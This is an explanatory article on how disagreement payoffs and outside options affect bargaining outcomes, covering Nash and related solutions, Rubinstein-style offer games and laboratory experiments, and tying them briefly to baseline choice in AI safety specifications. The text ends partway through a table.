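# How disagreement payoffs and outside options affect bargaining: the experiments, and what they mean for baselines in AI safety specifications

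## What is a disagreement payoff, and how much should it matter?

In a bargaining problem, two or more parties can all gain from an agreement but want different agreements, as when a buyer and a seller haggle over a used car or a union and an employer negotiate a wage. Each side's disagreement payoff is the value of what it has if the talks fail. The seller, for example, still has the car. A party with a better fallback should get a better deal. Bargaining theory predicts exactly how much better, and experimenters have been testing that prediction since the 1980s.

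The answer also matters to people who design AI safety specifications, which are formal statements of the outcomes or risks that an AI system must avoid. Anyone who uses a bargaining rule to combine several parties' preferences into one specification must choose a baseline from which to measure each party's gain or loss. This baseline has the same role as the disagreement payoffs.

### The cake and the disagreement point

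In the simplest case, two people divide a fixed sum of money, which economists call the cake. Suppose Ann and Ben can share £10 if they agree on how to split it. If they don't agree, Ann gets £4 and Ben gets £1. Those two amounts are their disagreement payoffs, and the pair (4, 1) is the disagreement point. A feasible agreement is any pair of non-negative amounts that adds up to £10 or less.

Ann and Ben get £10 between them if they agree and £5 if they don't. The £5 difference, the cake minus the two disagreement payoffs, is the surplus. Theorists assume that the surplus is positive, since otherwise the two would have nothing to bargain about.

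Ann and Ben must both agree to a deal, so Ann has no reason to accept less than £4, and Ben has no reason to accept less than £1. This still allows any division of the cake in which Ann gets between £4 and £9, so a theorist needs a rule to predict a single number.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the general framework. A bargaining problem consists of a set $S$ of payoff pairs that the parties could reach by agreement, and a point $d$, the disagreement point. A bargaining rule picks one pair from $S$ for each problem. Critics have long complained that this framework leaves out everything else about the negotiation, including its history, how the parties behave, and what they are dividing. One can read a rule as a forecast of what bargainers will do, as Nash read his, or as advice an arbitrator might give. Experiments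 can test the forecast directly, but they do not by themselves show that the advice is bad.

### Nash's solution

The first and best-known rule comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash assumed two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know exactly what the other wants. He measured their payoffs in utility, a number that represents a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. The unit and zero point of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

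Nash did not model offers and counter-offers. He asked what conditions a reasonable solution should meet and then worked out which solution met them. In the modern version that Kıbrıs gives, there are four:

- The parties do not settle on an agreement if another one would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both sides get the same.
- The choice of units and zero for either person's utility makes no difference to the actual agreement.
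- If some agreements become unavailable, but the one the parties would have chosen is still there, they still choose it.

Exactly one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs:

$$\max_{x_1,\,x_2}\ (x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2), \qquad x_1 \ge d_1,\ x_2 \ge d_2.$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are what the parties get from the agreement, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what they get without one.

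For a cake of money this is easy to solve, provided that both parties are risk-neutral. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between a gamble and its average payout for certain, so pounds can stand in for utility. Call the size of the cake $M$. The parties will not leave money on the table, so $x_2 = M - x_1$, and the product becomes

$$(x_1-d_1)(M-x_1-d_2).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $x_1$ to zero gives $M - d_2 + d_1 - 2x_1 = 0$, and therefore

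$$x_1 = \frac{M + d_1 - d_2}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{M - d_1 + d_2}{2}.$$

For Ann and Ben, $x_1 = (10 + 4 - 1)/2$, so Ann gets £6.50 and Ben gets £3.50. Each gains £2.50 over their own disagreement payoff, and the product of the gains is 6.25. If they split the cake £5 each, Ann gains £1 and Ben gains £4, for a product of 4. At £7 and £3 the product is 6, still less than 6.25.

The gains would be equal with other numbers too. Subtracting $d_1$ from the formula for $x_1$ leaves $(M - d_1 - d_2)/2$, which is half the surplus, and the other party gains the same amount. Nash observed that when the bargainers can use money as their measure of utility, the solution gives each "the same money profit".

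### Two other solutions, and when they agree

Nash's fourth condition, about unavailable agreements, attracted objections early on. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with a condition about new opportunities and showed that the resulting four conditions lead to a different unique solution. Their new condition, which Nash's rule can violate, is that you should not end up worse off if the set of possible agreements grows without raising the most that your opponent could hope for.

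Their rule gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. That gain is measured from the party's disagreement payoff to the most it could get while the other party still does no worse than its own disagreement payoff. Ann could get at most £9 and Ben at most £6, which is a gain of £5 for each. Their actual gains must therefore be equal, so the answer is again £6.50 and £3.50.

The egalitarian solution, from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), is simpler still. It gives both parties the same gain over their disagreement payoffs and makes that gain as large as possible. With £5 of surplus to share, each party gains £2.50, so the division is again the same.

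All three rules agree here because every pound Ann gives up goes to Ben, and because pounds measure what both of them care about. The most either party can gain is therefore the whole surplus, and the feasible agreements above the disagreement point form a symmetric triangle. Any rule that depends only on that triangle, treats the parties alike and wastes nothing must pick the middle of the long edge, where each party gains half the surplus.

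If either feature is missing, the rules can give different outcomes. Kıbrıs works through a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff rate between 0 and 1. The candidate wants a high rate, the Union wants a low one, and both get zero if the talks fail. This is mathematically the same as dividing a cake of size one, with the tariff as the candidate's share. When both sides are risk-neutral, all three rules set the tariff at 1/2.

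If the candidate is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the Nash solution drops to 1/3, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions drop only to about 0.38. Risk aversion thus hurts the candidate under all three solutions, but most under Nash's. If both sides are instead risk-neutral, but the Union's utility is measured in units half as large, the Union's numbers double. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions stay at 1/2, because neither depends on units. The egalitarian solution rises to 2/3, because it depends on comparing one party's gain with the other's, and the Union now appears to gain twice as much from each concession. Anyone who applies the egalitarian rule to gains that aren't measured in money therefore has to be able to defend a common scale for them.

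Laboratory bargaining over cash mostly avoids this problem. If subjects care only about their own money and are roughly risk-neutral over the few pounds at stake, an experimenter can test the prediction that the three rules share without first deciding which rule is right.

### What an extra pound should buy

Suppose Ann's disagreement payoff rises from £4 to £5, and nothing else changes. She now starts a pound higher, but the surplus has shrunk by a pound and she gets only half of it, so her share of the surplus falls by 50p. On balance the deal improves by 50p, from £6.50 to £7. If Ben's disagreement payoff rises by a pound instead, Ann's starting point stays where it was and her half of the surplus shrinks, so she loses 50p. The formula gives the same result:

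$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial d_1} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial x_1}{\partial d_2} = -\frac{1}{2}.$$

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, add the sizes of these two responses and call the sum the combined effect. The theoretical value is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, so a combined effect of 1 means that bargainers use their positions as fully as the theory predicts. A combined effect of 0 means that the disagreement payoffs don't affect the outcome.

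| Disagreement payoffs (Ann, Ben) | Surplus | Predicted deal (Ann, Ben) | Change for Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4, £1 | £5 | £6.50, £3.50 | – |
| £5, £1 | £4 | £7.00, £3.00 | +50p |
| £4, £2 | £4 | £6.00, £4.00 | −50p |
| £5, £0 | £5 | £7.50, £2.50 | +£1 |

The last row contains the most general form of the prediction. Move £1 of disagreement payoff from Ben to Ann, and the agreed division moves by £1 in the same direction. This follows from a property called translation invariance, which Kıbrıs states as

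$$F(S + \{z\},\, d + z) = F(S, d) + z.$$

If we add a fixed amount to everything a party could get, with or without an agreement, the rule $F$ gives that party exactly that much more. Nash's third condition already includes this requirement, since adding a constant only moves the zero of the utility scale.

The step from there to the £1 uses the agreements that neither Ann nor Ben would refuse. On a graph with Ann's money on one axis and Ben's on the other, these agreements fill a triangle with corners at (4, 1), (9, 1) and (4, 6). Shifting the triangle by +1 for Ann and −1 for Ben moves the corners to (5, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 5). This is the triangle for the new disagreement point (5, 0) with the same £10 cake, because the shift leaves the total unchanged. A translation-invariant rule must shift its answer in the same way, from (6.50, 3.50) to (7.50, 2.50). The argument also requires the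 rule to depend only on agreements that give each party at least its disagreement payoff, which is true of all three solutions when the parties divide money in this way.

This argument doesn't assume that the parties are equally strong. Suppose Ann is the tougher negotiator and always takes 70% of the surplus. An extra pound of her own disagreement payoff is then worth only 30p to her, since she would have won 70p of it anyway, while an extra pound for Ben costs her 70p. The two effects are no longer half a unit each, but their sizes still add up to exactly 1. Anbarci and Feltovich make the same point about the whole family of weighted Nash solutions, so it is worth testing the sum as well as each effect separately. Unequal bargaining skill could explain why the two effects differ in size, but a sum well below 1 needs another explanation.

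Risk aversion, at least in its standard forms, does not explain this. Under constant absolute risk aversion, a person's willingness to accept a given gamble in pounds does not depend on how much money they already have. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome then only rescales their utility, so the triangle argument still holds and Nash's solution still implies a combined effect of exactly 1. If either bargainer instead has constant relative risk aversion, where willingness depends on the gamble's size in proportion to the person's money, Anbarci and Feltovich give the combined effect as 1 or more, which would, if anything, make bargainers respond too much.

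The prediction also has support from outside the approach of stating conditions and deriving a rule from them. In the Nash demand game, Ann and Ben each state a demand at the same moment, without talking. If the demands total no more than £10, both get what they asked for; if not, both get their disagreement payoffs. If Ann expects Ben to demand £2, her best reply is to demand £8, and his best reply to £8 is £2, so neither has a reason to change. Every division of the full £10 that gives both at least their disagreement payoffs is stable in this way. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a criterion, risk dominance, for choosing among such stable outcomes. Anbarci and Feltovich explain that applying it to this game amounts to maximising the same product that Nash had used, so it also selects £6.50 and £3.50.

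### Equal shares of the cake or of the surplus

The obvious alternative is £5 each, which splits the cake equally, whereas £6.50–£3.50 splits the surplus equally. The two splits are the same when the disagreement payoffs are equal, and they differ more as the gap between those payoffs grows. Under an equal split of the cake, raising a player's disagreement payoff by £1 doesn't change what either player gets, so the combined effect is 0.

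Both splits are midpoints, but of different ranges. If we count every way of dividing the £10, Ann's share runs from nothing to £10, and the midpoint is £5 each. If we count only the divisions that both Ann and Ben would accept, her share runs from £4 to £9, and the midpoint gives her £6.50. Choosing between the splits therefore means deciding whether divisions that somebody would reject should help to define the middle. Nash excluded them, but a bargainer who thinks of the £10 as simply "ours to share" may well disagree.

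An equal split of the cake can give someone less than their disagreement payoff. If Ann's disagreement payoff were £6, she would lose £1 by accepting £5. An equal split of the surplus never leaves anyone worse off than no deal, because each party gets their disagreement payoff plus half the surplus.

Real bargainers seem to respond to disagreement payoffs, but less than theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) found that subjects responded only about half as much as predicted, both to their own disagreement payoff and to their opponent's. Adding a pound to a subject's disagreement payoff raised what they got from the bargain by roughly 25p, while theory predicts 50p.

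In an experiment like that one, the experimenter announces the disagreement payoffs and nobody can dispute them. Elsewhere, someone may have to decide what counts as disagreement. The problem is extreme in Treutlein's (2023) *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, where the agents cannot communicate and so have no talks to break off. Treutlein considers one disagreement point at which each agent simply pursues its own goals, and another, the threat point, at which each chooses its fallback action to improve its bargaining position. He leaves the choice between them open. Such choices affect the predicted outcome because, by the formula, a £2 difference in Ann's disagreement payoff changes her predicted share by £1.

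A disagreement payoff, in the strict sense, is what a bargainer receives when the parties reach no agreement, for instance because a deadline passes. An outside option is a payoff that a bargainer can take by leaving the negotiation. According to one influential theory, it should affect the deal only if it is worth more than the bargainer would get by staying.

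## Does an outside option change the deal if nobody would take it?

Suppose a firm and a worker can earn £1,000 a week together, and the worker has an offer of £400 a week from another employer. An economist might use Nash's formula with £400 as the worker's disagreement payoff and zero as the firm's. The predicted wage is £700, which is the £400 plus half of the £600 surplus. If the other employer raises its offer to £450, the predicted wage rises to £725.

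But a worker who earns £500 would not leave for £400 or £450, and the firm knows this, so it has no obvious reason to pay extra because of such a job. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, complained that economists had often "naively" treated outside options as disagreement payoffs. In their analysis, the firm and the worker split the £1,000 equally whether the other job pays £450, £400 or nothing. If it pays £600, the firm has to match that but need not pay more.

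The two predictions have names. Split-the-difference gives a party its outside option plus half of what remains. Deal-me-out divides the cake equally unless the option is worth more than half, in which case the party gets exactly the value of the option. If only one party has an option, worth $w$, and the cake is $M$, that party gets

$$\text{split-the-difference: } \frac{M+w}{2}, \qquad \text{deal-me-out: } \max\left(\frac{M}{2},\ w\right).$$

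### Offers, delays and a way out

Whether a threat to leave is believable depends on who can do what and when, which Nash's approach leaves out. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein published what became the standard game for modelling this. Ann proposes a division of the £10, and Ben accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he makes the next proposal. They alternate until one of them accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds.

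Delay costs them money, which pushes them to agree. Each round of waiting multiplies the value of everything by a discount factor $D$ between 0 and 1. If $D$ is 0.9, £10 one round from now is worth £9 today.

Ben now has an outside option. Whenever Ann makes him an offer, he can accept it, refuse it and make a counter-offer a round later, or leave and take $w$. If he leaves, Ann gets nothing. The option loses value with delay at the same rate as the cake.

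Game theorists solve such a game by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a plan for each player that remains a best reply to the other players' plans at every stage, including stages the players never reach. This rules out any threat that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

Measure everything as a share of the cake. Let $A$ be the share that Ann keeps when she proposes, and $B$ the share that Ben keeps when he proposes. If Ann refuses an offer from Ben, she gets to propose a round later, which is worth $DA$ to her now. Ben therefore offers her $DA$ and keeps the rest:

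$$B = 1 - DA.$$

When Ann proposes, Ben has two alternatives to accepting. Refusing and making a counter-offer is worth $DB$ to him now, and leaving is worth $w$. Ann has to match whichever is better:

$$A = 1 - \max(DB,\ w).$$

Take the case in which Ben would rather make a counter-offer than leave. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $A = 1 - D(1 - DA)$, so $A = 1/(1+D)$ and Ben gets $D/(1+D)$. This is consistent as long as $w$ is no larger than $D/(1+D)$. If $w$ is larger, Ann has to give Ben $w$ to keep him, and a counter-offer would bring him no more than that. Putting the cases together,

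$$\text{Ben's share} = \max\left(\frac{D}{1+D},\ w\right).$$

With $D = 0.9$, the fraction is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.474, so Ben gets £4.74 without any outside option. Ann gets the other £5.26 because she proposes first and Ben has to wait to reply. As the delay between offers shrinks, $D$ approaches 1, the fraction approaches one half, and the formula becomes deal-me-out.

Suppose Ben's option is worth £4, and he announces that he will leave unless Ann gives him £7. She offers £4.74. He accepts, because leaving would get him only £4. Ann can work this out in advance, so his announcement doesn't raise her offer. He would get the same £4.74 if his option were worth £2 or nothing.

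An option of £6 is different, because Ben would leave if Ann offered him £4.74. She has to offer him £6, but she doesn't have to offer more. If Ben refused the £6 and held out, he would have to offer Ann £3.60 on his turn, which is 90% of the £4 she could get by waiting to propose again. He would keep £6.40, but he would get it a round later, so it is worth only £5.76 to him today. He therefore takes the £6, and Ann gets all £4 of the surplus. Split-the-difference would have given him £8.

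So far the argument has assumed that each player makes the same proposal every time. More complicated plans, in which today's offer depends on what happened earlier, do not change the answer. Let $\bar{B}$ be the most that Ben could keep as proposer in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. When Ann proposes, she can then always secure at least $1 - \max(D\bar{B}, w)$, so when Ben proposes she will not accept less than $D$ times that amount. Hence

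$$\bar{B} \le 1 - D + D\max(D\bar{B},\ w).$$

The right-hand side grows by at most $D^2$, which is less than 1, for every unit that $\bar{B}$ grows, so the inequality fails whenever $\bar{B}$ exceeds the value of $B$ that solves the two equations above. The same reasoning applied to the least that Ben could keep shows that he never gets less than this value, so only one division is possible.

The result depends on when Ben can leave. In the game above, he can leave only when responding to an offer from Ann. If he can instead leave only after she has refused an offer of his, that offer can work as a take-it-or-leave-it demand, because refusing it may leave Ann with nothing. With $D = 0.9$ and an option worth £5, more than one division is then stable, and in one of them Ben gets £9. "Outside options don't matter unless they are better than staying" is therefore a theorem about a particular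 bargaining procedure, though a natural one. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys the wider family of such games.

### When the talks can end without anyone leaving

A game of offers and counter-offers can also justify Nash's formula, but the game has to end in a different way. In a 1986 article, Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed that the correct disagreement point depends on what pressures the bargainers to agree.

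Suppose Ann and Ben lose nothing by waiting, but after each refusal the talks end for good with probability $q$, perhaps because a rival buys what they are negotiating over or a regulator steps in. Ann then receives $d_1$ and Ben receives $d_2$. This is forced breakdown, as opposed to optional breakdown, in which the talks end only if somebody chooses to leave.

With forced breakdown, a proposer has to offer the other player what that player would expect from refusing. Now let $A$ and $B$ stand for the pounds that Ann and Ben keep as proposers out of a cake of $M$:

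$$M - A = q\,d_2 + (1-q)B, \qquad M - B = q\,d_1 + (1-q)A.$$

Solving the pair gives

$$A = \frac{M - d_2 + (1-q)\,d_1}{2-q}.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, $A$ approaches $(M + d_1 - d_2)/2$, which is Nash's solution. In the earlier example, where the payoffs are £4 for Ann and £1 for Ben, Ann gets £6.63 if the chance of collapse is 10% and £6.51 if it is 1%. Under Nash's solution she gets £6.50.

So the same £4 can add a lot to Ben's share or nothing, depending on how he would get it. The table shows what he gets from a £10 cake when Ann proposes first and has no fallback.

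| Value of Ben's fallback | He can leave and take it ($D = 0.9$) | He gets it if the talks collapse ($q = 0.1$) | Deal-me-out | Split-the-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £4.74 | £4.74 | £5 | £5 |
| £2 | £4.74 | £5.79 | £5 | £6 |
| £4 | £4.74 | £6.84 | £5 | £7 |
| £6 | £6.00 | £7.89 | £6 | £8 |

In the top row the two games have the same answer, since a 10% chance of losing everything costs as much, on average, as a 10% loss from delay. The answers differ once Ben's fallback is worth something. If the talks may collapse, each refusal risks leaving Ann with nothing, while Ben would still get £4. Refusing is therefore less risky for him than for her, which gets him a better deal even if the talks never collapse. If he has to leave the talks to collect the £4, it gives him no such advantage, because refusing an offer still costs him a tenth of what he could get, just as it would if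 he had no option.

Income that the parties receive during a dispute works the same way as a collapse payoff. Suppose that during a strike the worker draws £100 a week in strike pay and the firm earns £200 a week from goods it has in stock. Neither has to leave the negotiation to receive this income. The algebra is the same as before, with $1-D$ replacing $q$ and the dispute incomes replacing $d_1$ and $d_2$. When offers follow each other quickly, the predicted wage is (1,000 + 100 − 200)/2, or £450.

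The job elsewhere then acts as a floor under the wage. If it pays £400, the wage stays at £450. If it pays £480, the wage rises to £480. In general, the parties maximise the Nash product, but only over agreements that nobody would leave:

$$\max_{x_1,\,x_2}\ (x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 \ge w_1,\ x_2 \ge w_2.$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the outside options. If the disagreement payoffs are equal, the rule reduces to deal-me-out, with half the cake as the threshold. If they differ, each party's threshold is what it would get under Nash's solution without the option. For the worker in the strike, that is £450.

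The same job can be both an outside option and part of the disagreement payoff. If the firm might withdraw from the talks, say because it loses a contract, the worker could end up in the £400 job without having chosen to leave. Suppose that impatience and the risk of collapse both push the parties to agree, and that a quarter of the total pressure comes from the risk of collapse. When offers follow each other quickly, the game's outcome is Nash's solution with a quarter of the collapse payoff, here £100, as the worker's disagreement payoff. With no strike pay and no stock, the wage is £550. It would be £500 if only impatience mattered and £700 if only the risk of collapse did. An economist who wants to know how much an alternative job should affect wages therefore has to know what could end the negotiation as well as what that job pays.

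### The experiments of 1989 and 1991

In their 1989 experiment, Binmore and his co-authors tested the strategic prediction against the conventional method of putting outside options into Nash's formula. Both predict an equal or nearly equal split when the option is worthless, so the informative cases are those in which it is worth something but less than half the cake, like the £2 and £4 rows in the table. Split-the-difference predicts that Ben's share rises by 50p for every extra pound in his option. Deal-me-out predicts that his share stays the same until the option passes £5, then rises pound for pound.

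Binmore and colleagues report that the strategic prediction "performs well in comparison with the conventional predictor". This means that it did better than split-the-difference, not that subjects reasoned their way to the equilibrium.

A preference for equal splits is a simpler explanation for at least some of the evidence. People with that preference would also ignore a £2 or £4 option, without considering whether a threat was credible. Only an option worth more than half can distinguish this preference from deal-me-out, and even then not completely. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, describe deal-me-out as the agreement closest to equal payoffs among those that leave nobody worse off than no deal. A subject who wants equality but won't accept less than the option would therefore choose £5 when the option is £4 and £6 when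 it is £6, as a strategic bargainer would.

Experimenters can tell the two motives apart by keeping the payoffs the same and changing how the talks can end. *Do people exploit their bargaining power?* (Binmore, Morgan and colleagues, 1991) compared optional breakdown, where a bargainer collects a fallback only by leaving, with forced breakdown, where chance ends the talks. Suppose Ben's fallback is £4. Under optional breakdown, strategic bargainers and equality-minded ones should both settle at about £5 each. Under forced breakdown, strategic bargainers should move to about £7 for Ben and £3 for Ann, while those who want an equal split unless it gives someone less than their fallback should stay at £5 each. If Ben's fallback is £6, forced breakdown should give him £8 with strategic bargainers and £6 with equality-minded ones.

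The forced-breakdown condition is therefore the main test of the strategic account. A good fit for deal-me-out supports that account if it appears only under optional breakdown, but counts against it if it also appears under forced breakdown, because bargainers are then ignoring a payoff that should strengthen Ben's bargaining position. Navarro and Veszteg cite the 1989 and 1991 experiments together as cases in which deal-me-out predicted alternating-offers bargaining well, without separating the two kinds of breakdown.

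In their experiments, the fallback was what each subject received if the pair failed to agree, yet deal-me-out still came closest to the agreements on average. The agreements resembled what the strategic theory predicts for outside options, even though subjects were not following that theory, at least not in its standard form. A good fit for deal-me-out is therefore weak evidence of strategic reasoning unless the experimenter has also varied how the talks can end.

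### Leaving before the other side has spoken

In the alternating-offers game, Ben sees Ann's offer before he decides whether to leave. Ann knows how much would keep him and offers it, so he never leaves and no money is lost. In many real negotiations, people leave before they see the offer. A seller may accept another buyer's price without finding out what the first buyer would have paid, or an applicant may take a safe job before interviewing for a better one.

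Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1998) studied a game of this type, the Outside Option Game, in *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*. Binmore and colleagues had set out its rules in a 1995 working paper with the same title. One player, Ann, claims a share of the cake. At the same time, the other player, Ben, either claims a share or opts out. If he opts out, he gets a fixed payment and she gets nothing. If he stays in and the two claims add up to no more than the cake, each player gets the amount claimed plus half of anything left over. If the claims add up to more, both get nothing.

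Suppose the cake is £10 and Ben would get £4 by opting out. Then every division of the whole cake that gives him at least £4 is stable, so there are many stable agreements, as in the Nash demand game.

Failure to agree can also be stable. If Ann claims £7, Ben can get at most £3 by staying in, so he opts out and takes the £4. If Ben is going to opt out, Ann gets nothing whatever she claims, so she has no reason to lower her claim. Both would prefer an equal split, but neither can reach it by changing only their own choice.

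Even without such a deadlock, Ben may leave simply because he isn't sure what Ann will do. Suppose he plans to claim an amount $y$, and thinks there is a probability $p$ that the two claims will fit. Leaving aside any share of leftover money, staying in is worthwhile only if

$$p\,y \ge w.$$

If Ben has a £4 outside option, claiming £5 is worthwhile only if he is at least 80% sure that Ann will claim no more than £5. With a £2 option, he would need to be only 40% sure. So even though the £4 option should not affect the division, and Ben would never take it if he knew he could get £5, it can still affect whether there is a deal.

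This is a problem for deal-me-out when the option is large. Suppose Ben's option is worth £6. Deal-me-out gives him exactly £6, so he gains nothing by staying in, and any doubt about what Ann will claim is a reason to leave. With an expected division of £7 for him and £3 for her, he would stay in if he was at least about 86% sure of getting the £7. Ann may therefore do better by leaving him some of the £4 surplus than by claiming all of it and risking getting nothing. Under uncertainty, a player with a strong option may get more than the option is worth even if everyone is selfish, for reasons unrelated to splitting the difference.

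Hard bargaining can also lose a deal. Suppose that Ben has stayed in, and Ann thinks his claim is equally likely to be anywhere between £2 and £8. If she claims £2, the claims always fit, and with her half of the leftover she gets £3.50 on average. Her best claim is about £2.67, which raises her average to £3.56. But the claims then clash one time in nine, and both players get nothing. On average, Ann gains 6p and the pair lose £1.11. Her tougher claim is rational and needs no spite, because most of the money lost in a clash would have gone to Ben.

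In the 1998 experiment, subjects often failed to use all of the available surplus. Binmore and colleagues contrasted this inefficiency with economists' long-standing assumption that people will exploit any potential gains from trade. They could explain the losses with a model in which players reach an equilibrium "in an imperfect world". In that model, the losses are part of the equilibrium rather than noise around an efficient prediction.

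### What talking changes

If players take an outside option because they are uncertain about the other player, reducing that uncertainty should keep more of them bargaining. Feltovich and Swierzbinski (2011), in *The role of strategic uncertainty in games*, tested this with three versions of a Nash demand game in which one player had an outside option. In the basic game, the players could not communicate. In the chat version, they could first exchange non-binding messages, which economists call cheap talk. In the contracts version, they could also propose and accept binding agreements.

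Chat can help meet the condition $p\,y \ge w$ by raising $p$. If Ann and Ben have both written that they will claim £5, each has a reason to expect the other to do so, and neither would gain by claiming more if the other does as promised. But Ben still has to trust Ann to act on her message. Once they have signed a contract for £5 each, he compares a certain £5 with an option of £4, so he stays.

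Feltovich and Swierzbinski did find that efficiency rose and players opted out less from the basic game to the chat game, and again from the chat game to the contracts game. Players also became less likely to demand too little. That last result makes sense because a cautious player may make a low demand instead of opting out. Suppose a demand of £5 has a 70% chance of success, a demand of £4 has a 90% chance, and failure pays nothing. The lower demand is worth £3.60 on average and the higher one £3.50, so a careful player asks for £4, even though some of the cake may then go unclaimed. A player who can sign a contract for £5 doesn't have this reason to ask for less.

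Communication affected the types of agreement players reached as well as the number, so it is risky to compare outside-option experiments with different rules about talking. An option might look powerful in a game where players can't talk, because nervous players take it, but irrelevant in a game with contracts, because nobody needs it.

### Which payoffs can a bargainer safely ignore?

A fallback is a disagreement payoff if a party that neither agrees nor leaves would still receive it, and an outside option if the party has to leave to get it. A button that lets subjects quit early doesn't turn a disagreement payoff into an outside option if they would get the same money at the deadline.

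The combined effect is the sum of the responses to both sides' payoffs. It should be 1 for true disagreement payoffs, while deal-me-out predicts 0 for outside options that nobody would take. If Ben's option is good enough for him to leave, his share rises by a pound for each pound added to his option, and small changes in an option that Ann would not take have no effect. The sum is then 1 again, but all of it comes from the response to Ben's option.

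A combined effect of 0 can therefore fit the theory in one experiment and contradict it in another. Under strategic theory, subjects should ignore a £4 option that they would have to leave the bargaining to collect. But subjects who ignore £4 that they will receive if time runs out are giving up money, at least if their opponents would have yielded to a tougher stance.

The outside-option principle cannot explain why Anbarci and Feltovich found that subjects responded to changes in disagreement payoffs only about half as much as predicted. It could if those payoffs had been outside options too small to be worth taking. But one of the games they used was the Nash demand game, where players can end up with their disagreement payoffs without choosing to leave.

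## How far do agreements move when disagreement payoffs change?

To measure how bargainers respond to disagreement payoffs, an experimenter needs many bargains in which those payoffs differ by known amounts and little else changes. In their 2013 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich drew new disagreement payoffs at random for each round. According to a 2011 working-paper version, the experiment had eight sessions and 108 subjects, who each played 40 rounds, for a total of 2,160 bargains. Opponents changed from round to round, so subjects had little reason to build a reputation for toughness. Both players knew the amount to be divided and both disagreement payoffs before bargaining.

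The cake was £5 or £20. In each pair, the favoured player had a disagreement payoff of 25% to 45% of the cake, and the other player had one of 5% to 25%. If they reached no deal on the £5 cake, the favoured player would get £1.25 to £2.25 and the other would get 25p to £1.25.

Under Nash's formula, the favoured player's predicted share rises from 50% of the cake, when both disagreement payoffs are 25%, to 70%, when they are 45% and 5%. Neither payoff ever reaches half the cake, so an equal split always pays both players more than no deal, and subjects who liked equal splits could have one in every round.

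Some of the bargaining was a Nash demand game, in which each player makes one demand and the demands are simultaneous. The rest was an unstructured bargaining game, in which the players have a fixed amount of time and either can propose any division, as often as they like, or accept any proposal the other has made. The first acceptance determines the division. If time runs out, both get their disagreement payoffs.

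The predicted division is the same in both games, but the demand game involves much more guesswork because a player who asks for slightly too much loses the deal. In the unstructured game, that player can make another proposal.

### What the regression measures

To compare £5 cakes with £20 cakes, express every amount as a fraction of the cake. In its simplest form, the regression then fits the line

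$$x_i = a + b\,d_i + c\,d_j,$$

where $x_i$ is a player's demand or payoff, $d_i$ is that player's disagreement payoff, and $d_j$ is the opponent's. Nash's solution implies $a = b = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}$. If everyone split the cake equally, $a$ would still be one half, but $b$ and $c$ would both be zero. The combined effect is the size of $b$ plus the size of $c$.

The regression can estimate $b$ and $c$ separately only if the two disagreement payoffs aren't perfectly correlated. If every rise in one came with an equal fall in the other, the regression could estimate their combined effect, but not how much each contributed.

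In their 2017 paper, Anbarci and Feltovich summarise the published results. In the demand game, the own effect was about 0.2 and the opponent effect slightly smaller, so the combined effect was about 40% of the predicted 1. In the unstructured game, each effect was about 0.3, so the combined effect was about 60% of the prediction. The 2011 working paper has somewhat higher figures for the demand game, with a combined effect of 45% to 54%. Across its estimates, the own effect ranges from 0.24 to 0.32 and the opponent effect from 0.22 to 0.29. Anbarci and Feltovich revised the paper before publication, so the later figures are better to use. In both versions, all the estimates of the own and opponent effects are well below one half.

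It is tempting to read something into how similar the two effects are, but much of the similarity is arithmetic. Suppose that a pair always divides the whole cake and that the same line describes both players. Adding up their shares gives

$$x_i + x_j = 2a + (b + c)(d_i + d_j) = 1.$$

This holds for all disagreement payoffs only if $c = -b$. So whenever agreements in the unstructured game divide the whole cake, the two effects must be equal in size and opposite in sign, whether people respond strongly or weakly.

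Demands in the demand game don't have to add up to the cake, so the effects of a player's own disagreement payoff and the opponent's can differ in size. The own effect was slightly larger, so a pair's total demands rose when their total disagreement payoff rose. The difference is small, but it makes sense, because players lose less from a clash when both have more to fall back on.

Anbarci and Feltovich found the weak response to disagreement payoffs in both early and late rounds, so subjects who hadn't yet understood the game cannot account for all of it. They also found it with both cake sizes. Because the larger cake was four times the smaller, it is less likely that subjects were just being careless with small sums. But £20 is still a modest amount, and we can't infer from this result what people would do with a year's salary at stake.

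Different behaviour can also produce the same average slopes. If half the pairs always split the cake equally and the other half always split the surplus equally, the average slopes would be 0.25 and −0.25. The averages would be the same if every subject got 25p more when their own disagreement payoff rose by a pound and 25p less when the other subject's did. Only the individual agreements can distinguish the two cases.

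### One bargain on a £5 cake

Suppose the favoured player's disagreement payoff is £2.00 and the other player's is 50p. Nash's formula gives the favoured player (5 + 2 − 0.50)/2, or £3.25, which is 65% of the £5 cake. In the experiment, the favoured player averaged about 55% in the demand game and about 60% in unstructured bargaining. The table shows these percentages in money, assuming the pair divides the whole cake.

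| Division | Favoured player gets | Other player gets | Favoured player's gain | Other player's gain | Favoured player's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
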